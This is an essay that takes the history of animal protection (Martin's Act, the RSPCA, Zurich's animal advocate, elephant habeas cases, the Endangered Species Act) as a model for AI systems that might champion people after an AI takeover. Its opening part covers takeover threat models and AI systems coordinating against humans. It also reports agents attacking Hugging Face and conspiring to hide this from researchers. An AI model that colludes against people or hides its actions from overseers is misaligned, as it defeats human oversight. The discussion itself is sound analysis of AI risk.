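# Animal advocacy coalitions as a model for AI systems that champion human interests

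## The idea that AI systems could act as advocates for people

Animal advocacy is the effort to change how people treat animals through laws, court cases, consumer pressure and protected land. The animals take no part in it because they cannot vote, sue or offer legislators anything in return. Even so, advocates have won binding protections from societies that mostly did not care very much about animals. An international commission banned commercial whaling, the United States passed a statute to protect endangered species, and California voters set minimum space rules for the hens that lay their eggs.

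This idea applies the animal advocacy model to AI. If AI systems one day held most of the world's power, people would be in roughly the position animals are in now. Some of those systems might value people for their own sake and might win protections for them from other systems that are indifferent. Much would then depend on the quality of these advocates.

In this report, the *protected party* is the group that a protection is for and that lacks the power to secure it itself. This group is animals in the historical cases and people in the AI question. The *caring minority* are the few powerful actors who value the protected party's interests for their own sake. The *indifferent majority* are the powerful actors who neither value the protected party much nor wish it harm, which fairly describes how most people regard most animals. A caring minority can recruit allies, who may have different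 motives, and together they form an *advocacy coalition*.

### The fear, and an exception to it

Writers who compare people's future with animals' present usually mean it as a warning. In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that anyone wondering how super-intelligent cyborgs might treat ordinary humans should look at how humans treat less intelligent animals. He granted that the analogy is imperfect, but called it "the best archetype we can actually observe rather than just imagine" (quoted on Quotewise). The Financial Times, in *Planet of the Apps* (2016), its review of Harari, asked whether computers will one day treat us as we now treat chickens. *Which AI Risks Matter?* (Campanella, 2024) uses a common name for the worry, the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the human lineage, and gorillas' survival now depends on human decisions.

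AI systems could harm people without malice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, points to the current mass extinction of species, which people are causing without intending to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, also use animals as evidence. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they observe that human society recognises no animal rights or protections beyond those "set up according to our values and taste", such as the very limited laws on ecosystems and pets. They set those laws aside, but the exception deserves more attention. The laws exist because some people had those values and tastes and got the rest to go along.

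*Are We Their Chimps?*, a forum post, proposes that a superintelligent system would identify with humans somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. A commenter replies that chimps "don't have a lot of rights". The author responds by citing Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent her life speaking up for them, and the commenter answers that most people, including clever ones, still don't care much about chimp rights. Both points are right as far as they go, but they leave open when one advocate like Goodall is enough to protect the group she speaks for.

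### Why a balance of power may leave people out

An advocate needs someone to persuade, so the idea presupposes a *multipolar world*, in which many AI systems, or groups of them, hold power and none rules the rest. If a single system ruled, the outcome would depend on that system's own aims. Researchers disagree about which future is more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it hard to call, since one AI might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough, or several might merge or jointly build a successor. In *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, Guive Assadi gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to a "software intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement by AI on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, he expects AI systems to gain power gradually inside the human economy.

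The other assumption behind the fear is that many of these systems will be *misaligned*, meaning that their aims will differ from those their developers intended. Bengio and colleagues trace the problem to training models to imitate human answers and to earn rewards, since either method can leave a system with aims that nobody chose. Almost any aim gives a system reason to avoid shutdown and to gain control of its surroundings. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. Hinton thinks a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that its instructors could hardly have meant that. He does not find this very reassuring, because at present, he says, "their main concern is not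 our well-being".

A misaligned AI system might pursue aims its developers never intended without being hostile to people. It might still place some small value on them, or in principle value them more than its developers wanted.

A balance of power protects those who hold some of the power. Two nuclear states keep the peace because each can destroy the other, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this arrangement fails once one side can be sure of winning. Some people hope that rival AI systems would hold one another in check, much as the branches of the American government are meant to, but people who could no longer threaten or reward anyone would not be part of that balance. The blog Bayesian Investor describes a possible result in which AI systems deal with one another through voluntary cooperation, with checks and balances, but act towards humans as "an unchecked government that has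 little need for humans". The European powers similarly kept a rough balance among themselves for much of the nineteenth century while dividing up most of Africa.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a hen to make the same point, that property rules among the strong can be perfectly stable without protecting the weak. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his own barn concludes that the farmer is stealing. Similarly, other AI systems might not see an AI that robs people as a thief or refuse to deal with it.

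Rivalry sometimes helps bystanders. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, and that must decide whether to trade with them or rob them. If several such systems compete and humans can move between them, each system restrains itself, because taking everything would drive its humans away and end its future income. Even humans with nowhere to go can make robbery unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough for subsistence. But these protections depend entirely on human output, so they would fail if AI systems could make everything they need without us. People would then need an actor that has power of its own and chooses to use some of it on their behalf.

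### Five conditions

For such advocacy to work, five things have to hold:

1. Some powerful actors care about the protected party.
2. The others are indifferent, not hostile, and do not act as one bloc.
3. Institutions exist that bind the indifferent.
4. Protection costs the indifferent little.
5. Protection lasts as power and values change.

Opinion is sharply divided on whether any AI system will care about people. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to stating the advocacy idea. If developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, they write, people might get a tenth of the universe by making a great many AIs and hoping that the good ones "strike a deal for us". But they think developers are nowhere near able to succeed even a tenth of the time, and that a thousand AIs with slightly different strange aims are no better than one. Their *Won't AIs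 care at least a little about humans?* adds that the caring must be of the right kind, since even conservation-minded people might edit the parasites out of nature if they could. Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he estimates a chance of perhaps 85 per cent that AI systems which had seized power would have at least some small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone who cares would pay them. One reader commented that he could not go above 10 to 15 per cent. These are guesses, and Greenblatt presents his as such. The researcher Paul Christiano and Soares have argued the underlying question at length.

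It is easier to argue that AI systems would be indifferent to people than that they would care about them. Greenblatt thinks it unlikely that AI systems would actively want people dead, and puts the chance of extinction from that motive after a takeover at only about 4 per cent. The other half of the condition, that AI systems would act as a bloc, is harder to defend. If all the AI systems that matter made decisions as a single party, a minority that cared about people could not exploit rivalries or win swing votes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to cooperate in roughly this way, because they may be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty or jointly build a third system that both sides trust, which people cannot do. The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also expresses doubt that developers could play such systems off against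 each other.

Assadi reasonably replies that rational parties fail to reach agreements because they hide information and cannot bind their future selves, and he sees no reason why either difficulty should vanish for AI. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and a system built jointly to enforce an agreement might contain one party's back door. He also asks why AI systems and people should be on opposite sides, when each side could as easily include both. Recent events give the pessimists some support. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and according to Hinton they worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide what they had done from the researchers. But those agents came from one company, so the attack doesn't show how rival systems with different aims would behave.

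Caring actors also need some way to make others comply. Advocates for animals could use courts, legislatures and treaties that people had already built for their own purposes. Assadi thinks property law could help protect people in the same way. The other forty-nine American states could seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, but they refrain mainly because doing so would destroy everyone's trust in property. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions. Nobody can predict when the humans there would take over, but it would be odd to expect the mice to stay in control. Assadi concedes one plausible case in which total expropriation benefited those who carried it out, the colonisation of Tasmania, where the settlers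 found no authorities to negotiate with. His argument seems strongest if AI systems develop within human institutions, and much weaker if they arrive as a separate society with its own institutions.

The condition on the resources needed to protect people looks the most favourable of the five. Greenblatt reckons that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI-run industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. A comment on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a similar range, between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The burden rises steeply, however, if many AI systems are racing each other and cannot agree to slow down, because any system that spared people would fall behind. Such a race could happen in a multipolar world. The protection that takes the fewest resources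 is also not very pleasant. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight motive to protect people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

Bengio and colleagues are most pessimistic about durability. They expect any bargain between people and a self-preserving AI to hold only until the AI has the capabilities it needs for a takeover. That objection does not apply to a protection that rests on a third party's values, because such a protection does not depend on people's strength. But it lasts only if the advocates, and whatever systems succeed them, keep both their values and their share of power.

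### Three kinds of advocate

An actor can defend people for different reasons, and the reason determines when it will stop.

Some advocates care for their own reasons. Hinton proposes this kind of advocate in an interview with Zhao (2025), where he says developers should design superintelligent systems to care about humans the way a mother cares for her infant. The infant can't pay its mother or give her orders, and Goodall's chimpanzees are in a similar position. An advocate of this kind keeps helping even after those it protects have nothing left to offer in return, which is why the first of the five conditions requires caring and not just support.

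A hired agent works for people because they pay it or direct it. A lawyer is a hired agent, and so is an AI system that handles someone's insurance claim. Such agents may be very effective without caring about humanity, but they serve whoever is in a position to instruct them, and even a perfectly loyal agent is of little use to someone who can no longer afford one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how ordinary people could lose that position without any AI betraying them. In this account, companies replace workers with AI, grow richer, and use the money to push states and culture towards more replacement, until the mechanisms that gave ordinary people influence stop working. The paper concludes that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

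Some allies protect others only because they benefit from doing so. Farmers look after bees because bees pollinate their crops. Assadi's AI systems, which respect human property to keep their own property safe, would be allies of this kind, as would the AI that treats its humans gently for fear that they might leave. Such allies can add a lot of strength to a coalition, but they leave it when they no longer benefit.

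Animals have never hired advocates, so the history of animal protection offers no lessons about hired agents, but it offers many about the other two kinds of advocate, who often worked together. People also have advantages that animals never had. They can speak, they can write laws while they still hold power, and they are building the AI systems.

### Animals as evidence about AI

Most writers who have brought animals into the debate about AI did so to warn of its dangers. The forum post *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk* argues that animals could once have prevented factory farming by stopping humans from becoming so intelligent, or by making sure that humans valued animal welfare, but that it is now too late. Conitzer asks how ants could have aligned humans with the interests of ants, given that humans have options no ant could have imagined. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent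 AI Agents* (2025) proposes the "Shepherd Test", based on the relationship between humans and animals, in which an AI would have to recognise and avoid the ethical risks of domesticating humans.

One reason for hope, Christiano has argued, is that people do devote a little of their resources to what weaker creatures want. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology to argue that powerful agents with divergent goals mostly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. Its evidence concerns agents that each have some power, so it applies more to how AI systems would treat one another than to how they would treat people who have none. Bengio and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from biology. They write that a predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction without endangering itself, but AI systems are designed to do what people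 do, which makes them more like an invasive species that moves into the same niche. Assadi cites the writer Katja Grace's point that people fail to trade with ants mainly because the two cannot communicate, whereas AI systems and people can.

Nearly all of this work contains little history. It gives the dodo and the chicken a sentence each and mentions the laws that did protect animals only in passing. Yet the statutes, court judgments, treaty votes and election results can be used to work out who cared about animals, what people who did not care had to give up, and what happened when governments changed or an industry fought back. Most farmed animals have gained very little from these laws, and an honest reading of the record has to explain that as well as the protection of whales.

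## Prosecutors, guardians and lawsuits on behalf of animals since 1822

Britain passed the first modern law against cruelty to animals in 1822, after four earlier bills had failed. Two of those, in 1800 and 1802, would have banned bull-baiting, in which dogs attacked a tethered bull for sport. In 1809 Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, proposed to punish wanton cruelty to horses and cattle, and the MP William Windham helped to defeat him. Windham asked whether a court should punish the driver, the owner or the passenger when a hired driver beat a horse. He also complained that the bill would punish carters and drovers but leave the sports of the gentry alone. He had a point, and it helps to explain why a similar bill eventually passed, since the men who voted on it were giving up very little.

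### Martin's Act and the society that enforced it

Richard Martin, an Irish MP, got an animal protection bill through the Commons in 1821, but the Lords stopped it. Members laughed so loudly at a proposal to protect asses that the *Times* reporter could not hear the speech. Martin tried again in 1822. In the debate printed in Hansard's *Ill treatment of cattle bill*, he claimed the support of the London magistrates and of every pulpit in the city. He won the second reading by 29 votes to 18, with more than 600 of the House's 658 members not voting.

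Some of the resistance came from people who shared Martin's aim. Hansard records that at the third reading a Mr Buxton, probably the anti-slavery campaigner Thomas Fowell Buxton, asked Martin to withdraw the bill and return with a better one. James Scarlett said that he too disapproved of cruelty, but could not see which acts the law would cover and which it would not. He asked why it should not also punish people for boiling lobsters or eating oysters alive. Martin thought he had the majority and went ahead with the bill.

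His coalition included Evangelical Christians, clergymen, magistrates, Erskine in the Lords, and opponents of slavery such as William Wilberforce. Its members had different aims. When supporters met in 1824 to found a society to enforce the Act, the chairman said one aim was to spread moral feeling among "the lower orders", so that they would behave more like the classes above them. People who mainly wanted orderly streets could therefore support the cause alongside people who cared about horses.

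*An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle*, passed by the UK Parliament in 1822, protected horses, mules, asses, sheep and cattle. It left out dogs, cats, poultry and every wild animal, and bull-baiting continued for some years, as the historian Hilda Kean (2022) notes in *Martin's Act agreed July 1822*. A magistrate could fine an offender between ten shillings and five pounds, and could send anyone who did not pay to prison for up to three months. The Act created no inspectors, so somebody had to see the offence, swear a complaint and start the prosecution within ten days. If the magistrate found the complaint frivolous, the complainant risked having to pay the accused up to twenty shillings.

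The Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, later the RSPCA, took on that work. The clergyman Arthur Broome organised it, and its founders set up one committee to publish tracts and sermons and another to inspect markets, streets and slaughterhouses. The RSPCA (1972) describes magistrates who regarded the Act as little more than a joke. Martin prosecuted a street seller, Bill Burns, for beating a donkey. When the magistrates seemed about to let Burns off, Martin had the donkey led into court to show them its wounds. They fined Burns, and comedians turned the case into a popular song.

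The society's inspectors soon secured 63 convictions, mostly of men working at Smithfield Market. By January 1826, however, the society owed nearly £300. Broome went to a debtors' prison, and much of the work stopped for almost two years. In 1832 the society could again afford two inspectors, whom it paid ten shillings a week plus a share of the fines. Parliament was slow to extend the law. In 1824 the attorney-general opposed a bill that he understood would punish negligence as well as wilful cruelty. According to Hansard, another member mocked a colleague for weeping for oxen after voting to keep 73,000 soldiers subject to flogging. The next year, Hansard records, the Commons voted 33 to 23 against even letting Martin introduce a wider measure. Parliament did not ban baiting and animal fights until 1835, in a law that Countryfile's *A terrier thrown from a speeding van and other amazing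 animal rescues* describes as the society's first big success.

The arrangement has lasted two centuries. According to the RSPCA's *Our role in animal cruelty prosecutions*, the charity prosecuted 585 people in 2025 and brings about 85 per cent of all cases under the Animal Welfare Act 2006. It has no statutory powers and relies on the right of anyone in England and Wales to bring a private prosecution. The criminologists Hughes and Lawson (2011) call it a seeming paradox that a private body leads the policing of a crime. The charity now wants to hand prosecutions to state prosecutors. EMM Legal, in *The RSPCA and Private Prosecutions*, expects this to lead to fewer prosecutions.

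Private prosecution can also be abused. In 2021 a judge found that a smaller charity, Animal Protection Services, had pursued cases "with no evidential basis", and the regulator later found misconduct or mismanagement in how its trustees ran it, according to Civil Society's *Trustees of charity that prosecuted animal abusers criticised by regulator* (2026). A minister acknowledged in the Ministry of Justice's *Animal Welfare* (2025) that the government keeps no detailed data on individual private prosecutions. It would therefore have had trouble spotting a pattern.

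The larger limit is that cruelty prosecutions do little for animals on lower-welfare farms. The RSPCA's *Trustees' Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) puts the number of these animals at over a billion. A cruelty case works best against someone who treats an animal much worse than others do, and these farms all treat their animals in much the same way.

### Standing

In a criminal case the animal is evidence, as Burns's donkey was. The prosecutor enforces a public rule and need not show that anyone in particular has a claim. In a civil case the plaintiff must have *standing*, the right to bring the case. In American federal courts, this means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. An animal can suffer an injury, but it cannot instruct a lawyer, and most legal systems class it as property.

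Advocates have therefore looked for people who can sue over their own injuries instead. Marc Jurnove, a regular visitor to a game farm on Long Island, complained that the government's weak rules let the farm keep a chimpanzee in isolation. In 1998 a federal appeals court in Washington gave him standing because the sight had distressed him and spoiled his enjoyment of the animals, but it did not count the chimpanzee's own distress. This is an odd way to protect an animal, and it fails where the public can't see the animals, as in most farms and laboratories. Legislatures can make it easier to sue, as Congress did for endangered species. In 2004 a federal appeals court in California said that nothing in the Constitution prevents Congress from letting animals sue in their own names, but that Congress had not done so.

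The other solution is a *guardian*, a person or body legally appointed to act for someone who cannot act for themselves in law. Courts have long used guardians for small children, and the Swiss canton of Zurich tried something similar for animals.

### Zurich's animal advocate

In the late 1980s Swiss campaigners sought the right for animal charities to join cruelty prosecutions as a party. Zurich instead offered its voters a milder counter-proposal, a single official lawyer for animals in criminal cases, and 83 per cent approved it on 2 June 1991, according to the Stiftung für das Tier im Recht's *Amtsverständnis und Ziele des neuen Rechtsanwalts für Tierschutz in Strafsachen* (2007). The first person to hold the post was a former chief prosecutor of the canton.

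Antoine Goetschel, who helped design the office and took it over in November 2007, explained why it was needed at a press conference, *99 Tage Tieranwalt* (Goetschel, 2008). An injured person has rights in the attacker's trial, but when the victim is an animal, those rights belong to its owner, who is usually the accused. The advocate therefore had the right to see the police reports, call for witnesses and experts, question the accused, and appeal if prosecutors dropped a case or a penalty was too low. In one of his first cases, the authorities had dropped proceedings over a starved dog because, they said, its shaggy coat hid how thin it was.

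Much of Goetschel's work was comparing cases. Few prosecutors knew animal law, and he had a database of past Swiss decisions. In Swissinfo's *Lawyer lends his voice to the animals*, he said he would cite a similar case with a fine of 800 francs and argue that a worse one deserved at least 2,000. The early effect on penalties was small. The average fine in 25 of his first cases was 520 francs, compared with a national average of 458 in 2006, which he said did not satisfy him.

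The effect on the number of cases looks larger. Zurich handled 172 cases in 2009, while the canton of Valais recorded one, as the journalist Susanna Ellner (2010) reported in *Die Stimme der Tiere verstummt*. Valais has roughly a quarter of Zurich's population, so population alone doesn't explain the gap, and better treatment of animals is unlikely to explain the rest. Zurich's veterinary office could also take part in prosecutions, so the whole difference can't be credited to the advocate, who cost 70,000 francs a year.

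However, only 21 of the 145 animals in Goetschel's first three months of cases were farm animals, in a country with more than 11 million of them. Another 90 were dogs, which neighbours are more likely to see. In February 2010 he represented a 22-pound pike, arguing that an angler who had fought it for ten minutes should have cut the line (Paterson, 2010, *The hoof, the whole hoof...Swiss to vote on legal rights for animals*). Goetschel lost, which amused Swiss anglers. He told the Los Angeles Times that "fish don't get much sympathy" (*Lawyers for animals?*, 2010).

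A few weeks later Switzerland voted on whether to copy Zurich. The charity Swiss Animal Protection had collected the signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have put an advocate into every animal cruelty case (Fedlex, 2009). It argued that good laws were going unenforced, according to DW's *No appeal* (2010). The federal government replied in the Bundesrat's message to parliament (2008) that cantons could already appoint a public advocate, and that forcing them to would intrude on their autonomy. Farmers' groups called the plan a waste of taxpayers' money. The Independent's *Swiss say no to animal lawyers* reported that 70.5 per cent voted against, on a turnout of just over 45 per cent. One newspaper preview had expected 70 per cent support. Even the city canton of Basel gave the amendment only 44.3 per cent, according to the official results in the Bundesamt für Statistik's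 *Tierschutzanwalt-Initiative*.

Goetschel had warned the campaigners that they were putting the existing post at risk. In Zurich, 63.5 per cent voted no, and some cantonal politicians began calling for the post to be abolished. In April 2010 the cantonal parliament unanimously approved a package of changes to bring its procedures into line with a new federal code, which allowed only government authorities to take part in criminal cases. Because Goetschel was an outside lawyer, the vote ended his office, though nobody noticed until later. A Green politician admitted in Swissinfo's *Animal lawyer 'accidentally' sacked* that "we voted on something and we didn't know what it meant."

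In 2011, a lawyer inside the veterinary office took over the work, with 40 per cent of a full-time job to do it. Enforcement continued, at least nationally. The Tages-Anzeiger's *Straftaten an Tieren werden «oftmals bagatellisiert»* (2020) reports that Swiss authorities judged 1,933 offences against animals in 2019, after two decades of steady growth. But the role in Zurich lost its independence. The Austrian state of Tyrol has the same problem, since its official ombudsman for animals, the Tierschutzombudsmann Tirol, also works as a government vet and advises on managing bears and wolves. An official in that position may well hesitate to challenge colleagues.

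### Habeas corpus for elephants

Goetschel helped enforce existing laws, whereas the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal group, asks judges to recognize new rights. It uses *habeas corpus*, the procedure by which a court makes a jailer justify holding a prisoner. The procedure suits advocates because someone else can usually petition on the prisoner's behalf, but the prisoner must be a legal person.

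The group's best-known client was Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo since the 1970s. In a 2005 experiment, she repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in a mirror, which suggests that she recognised herself. In June 2022, New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two. The majority said that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that legal rights go with legal duties, which an elephant cannot bear. It also feared the consequences for pet owners, farmers and researchers if Happy won, and said that the legislature should make any such change. It added that the sanctuary where the group wanted to move Happy would still confine her.

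Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that courts had once used the writ for enslaved people and for wives and children, whom the law did not then treat as full persons either. Infants have rights but no duties, so his argument seems stronger on that point. The majority's worry about consequences, which closely resembles Scarlett's worry about lobsters, is harder to answer. Martin could answer Scarlett with a list of farm animals, but a judge who declares one elephant a person cannot as easily say where the principle stops.

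Colorado's Supreme Court was more united, ruling six to nil in January 2025 against five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. It held that the state's habeas law covers only persons and that an elephant is not a person, however intelligent. Later that year the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected a petition for seven chimpanzees. A few judges have shown unease. In 2018 Eugene Fahey, of New York's highest court, agreed to reject a chimpanzee's case on procedural grounds but wrote that a chimpanzee was plainly "not merely a thing". In an exception to these defeats, a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia in 2016, and she was moved to a sanctuary in Brazil.

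### A monkey in Ecuador and a river in New Zealand

Ecuador's judges had a broader legal basis, because the country's 2008 constitution gives rights to nature and lets anyone ask a court to enforce them. Estrellita, a woolly monkey, had lived for 18 years in the home of a librarian, Ana Burbano. In 2019 the authorities seized the monkey because keeping a wild animal was illegal, and sent her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. Burbano had sought habeas corpus to get her back.

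In January 2022, after Estrellita had died, the Constitutional Court held by seven votes to two that individual animals have rights as part of nature, and that habeas corpus can sometimes protect them. It found that taking Estrellita from the forest and keeping her as a pet had violated her rights, and that officials had also violated them by moving her without examining her particular needs. The court told the environment ministry to write better rules and the national ombudsman to draft an animal rights law. But it did not treat animals as equal to people, and it accepted that humans eat other species. The ruling therefore avoided the consequence that the New York majority feared most.

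A 2017 Act made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person and settled a dispute over the Crown's control of it, which Māori of the river had contested since the nineteenth century. Two guardians jointly speak for the river, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the *iwi*, or tribes, with interests in it. The Act lists the values that must guide them, and the settlement included a fund of NZ$30 million for the river's health. These guardians are much more secure than Zurich's advocate was, because any government that abolished them would be breaking an agreement with people who can vote, sue and protest. But their powers are modest. The Act did not change existing private property rights, and a hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's upper reaches.

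### Who decides what an animal wants

Advocates for animals cannot ask their clients what they want, as advocates for people usually can, and they disagree among themselves about how animals should be treated. Lewis Gompertz, who ran the early SPCA after Arthur Broome, refused to eat meat or ride in a coach, while Richard Martin told the Commons that he had no objection to people beating a horse as long as they were not inhumane about it.

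People who claim to speak for the same captive animal can disagree about what is good for it. The Bronx Zoo argued that its elephant Happy knew her keepers and that a move might harm her, while the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that she needed space and company. Neither side could prove it was right. The case of Keiko, the orca from the film *Free Willy*, is a reason not to assume that freedom is always best. His supporters spent years and millions of dollars preparing him for the wild. He left Icelandic waters in 2002, swam to Norway, sought out human company and died there the next year. Researchers who tracked him concluded that the release had failed, though some of those who worked on it still think he had a better life than in his tank.

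Euthanasia causes more bitter disputes. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) puts down most of the animals that enter its shelter in Virginia, and says it takes the ones nobody else will and spares them a worse end. The no-kill movement regards this as a betrayal. Many cat charities neuter strays and release them, but bird conservationists object because the cats keep hunting. The legal scholar Gary Francione would go further than neutering strays and let domesticated species die out, because he thinks breeding animals to depend on us is wrong in itself. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reply in *Zoopolis* (2011) that this would wrong the animals it is meant to respect, and that domesticated animals should count as fellow citizens with a say in how they live.

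A court can object when an advocate seems to put its cause before its client. In 2015 PETA sued a photographer on behalf of Naruto, a macaque in Indonesia, claiming that the monkey owned the copyright in pictures he had taken of himself with the photographer's camera. Two years later PETA settled, and the photographer agreed to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques. The appeals court still ruled against Naruto, and it criticised PETA for dropping his claim once its own interests were safe.

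Letting the animal choose is a partial remedy. In the 1970s the biologist Marian Dawkins gave hens a choice between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Most preferred the run. Some hens that had known only cages chose the cage at first, but began choosing the run once they had experienced it.

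## The US Endangered Species Act and protected areas

Campaigners for endangered species can avoid many of these disputes because they can work to keep a species in existence without knowing what any one animal would choose. In the United States their main tool is the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which the Senate passed by 92 votes to 0 and the House by 355 to 4. According to the Los Angeles Times' *On 25th Anniversary, Endangered Species Act Elicits Admiration, Ire*, the law attracted little attention at the time, and few lawmakers foresaw the fights it would start.

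### Why almost nobody voted against it

Environmental groups had by then become a powerful force in Congress, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Congress Protects Endangered Species*. Members who didn't care much about wildlife had other reasons to support the bill. The House committee that handled it pointed out that an undiscovered plant might hold a cure for cancer, and wrote that "sheer self-interest impels us to be cautious". Few members could have named a dam or sawmill in their district that the law would stop, so voting for it seemed to have no downside.

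The Act's wording turned out to matter more than its margin of passage. A 1966 law had required federal agencies to preserve habitats only "insofar as is practicable and consistent with" their primary purposes, and the Nixon administration's bill kept that phrase. A Sierra Club representative warned at a House hearing that courts could read it to mean that an agency's other purposes would always take priority. Congress removed the phrase, and the U.S. Supreme Court later treated the omission as evidence that Congress had deliberately put endangered species first, though it seems doubtful that many members knew they were doing so when they voted.

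Under the Act, government biologists decide whether a species is endangered or threatened, which means likely to become endangered soon. Once a species is listed, every federal agency must ensure that anything it does, funds or permits is unlikely to jeopardise the species or damage habitat the government has marked as critical. The agency consults one of two wildlife services, which writes an opinion on the project and, if the danger is serious, looks for a safer alternative. The Act also bars everyone from "taking" an endangered animal, which includes harassing, harming, hunting, wounding or killing it. People who expect to kill some animals by accident, such as fishing crews, can apply for a permit.

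Congress let the public help enforce the Act, including against the government. Anyone can petition to add a species to the list, and anyone with standing can bring a *citizen suit*, a case against an agency, company or individual that is breaking the Act. Plaintiffs must generally give 60 days' notice, and a judge can order the other side to pay their legal fees. The Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act* says lawsuits play a major role in enforcing many, perhaps most, of the law's provisions. Unlike the early RSPCA, which prosecuted cattle drovers and donkey sellers, American wildlife groups often sue the government.

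### The snail darter and the Tellico Dam

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would flood 16,500 acres, including good farmland and the site of Echota, once the sacred capital of the Cherokee. Opponents sued under a law other than the Endangered Species Act and delayed the dam until late 1973, when a judge accepted TVA's environmental impact statement.

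That summer David Etnier, a zoologist at the University of Tennessee, had found a new species in the river, a three-inch fish called the snail darter. Four months later Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. The dam's opponents, whom EBSCO describes as a coalition of environmentalists and local farmers and landowners, petitioned the government to list the fish, and in 1976 they sued again. Many of the farmers presumably saw the fish as a way to keep their land.

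By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody seriously disputed that the reservoir would wipe out the only known population or destroy its habitat. The trial judge had refused to stop the dam, which was about 80 per cent complete, because abandoning it would waste some $53 million of the $78 million already spent. An appeals court overruled him. Congress, meanwhile, kept funding the project, and its appropriations committees wrote in their reports that the Act did not apply to the dam.

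In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in favor of protecting the fish. Chief Justice Warren Burger conceded that it might seem curious to halt a dam that had cost more than $100 million for a small fish, but he found that the Act's language "admits of no exception". The committees' remarks did not change this, because Congress cannot repeal a law through statements in a spending report. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, predicted that Congress would soon amend the Act, and it did so within months.

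### The committee that can permit an extinction

The amendment created the Endangered Species Committee, a group of six senior federal officials and a member from each affected state. People call it the "God Squad" because it can let a project go ahead even if a species dies out as a result. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the committee must first find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation.

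In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam from the Act, though the dam's supporters had expected it to. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, said the project's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. Tennessee's members of Congress then attached a clause to a spending bill that exempted Tellico by name. The House adopted the clause in under a minute, with few members present. President Carter reluctantly signed the bill, and TVA closed the dam's gates that November.

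The fish survived anyway. Biologists had moved some to another river, others turned up elsewhere, and the government took the snail darter off the list in 2022. In 2025 the Yale biologist Thomas Near and colleagues concluded that it was an eastern population of a known species and had never been a separate one. Zygmunt Plater, who had argued for the fish in the Supreme Court, was not persuaded.

For decades the committee had little effect. It exempted a dam in Wyoming in 1979 and some logging in northern spotted owl habitat in Oregon in 1992, and the government withdrew the second exemption after a lawsuit, according to The Lens' *Trump's 'God Squad' blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico* (2026). The committee met again on 31 March 2026 for about 15 minutes and voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico.

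The committee acted under a clause, never used before, that requires it to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds that national security requires one. Brown (2026) reported in *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* that Pete Hegseth made that finding during the war with Iran and argued that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened the country's energy supplies. The advocates' success in court had thus become an official reason to set the law aside.

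The exemption covers every current lease in the area and any the government issues through 2029. Rice's whale lives in these waters, and federal scientists estimated in 2022 that 51 remained. The fisheries service had found in 2025 that drilling without precautions could jeopardise the species' survival.

It is unclear how much protection the whales have lost in practice. *What 'God Squad' exemption?* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the same service insisted three weeks later that other offshore regulations still protected them. *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026) reports that the exemption order itself keeps some of the existing precautions. No court has yet decided whether the exemption is lawful. District judges dismissed three challenges to it in November 2026. In the last, the judge held that Congress had reserved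 such cases for the appeals courts, where others are pending.

### What counts as harm

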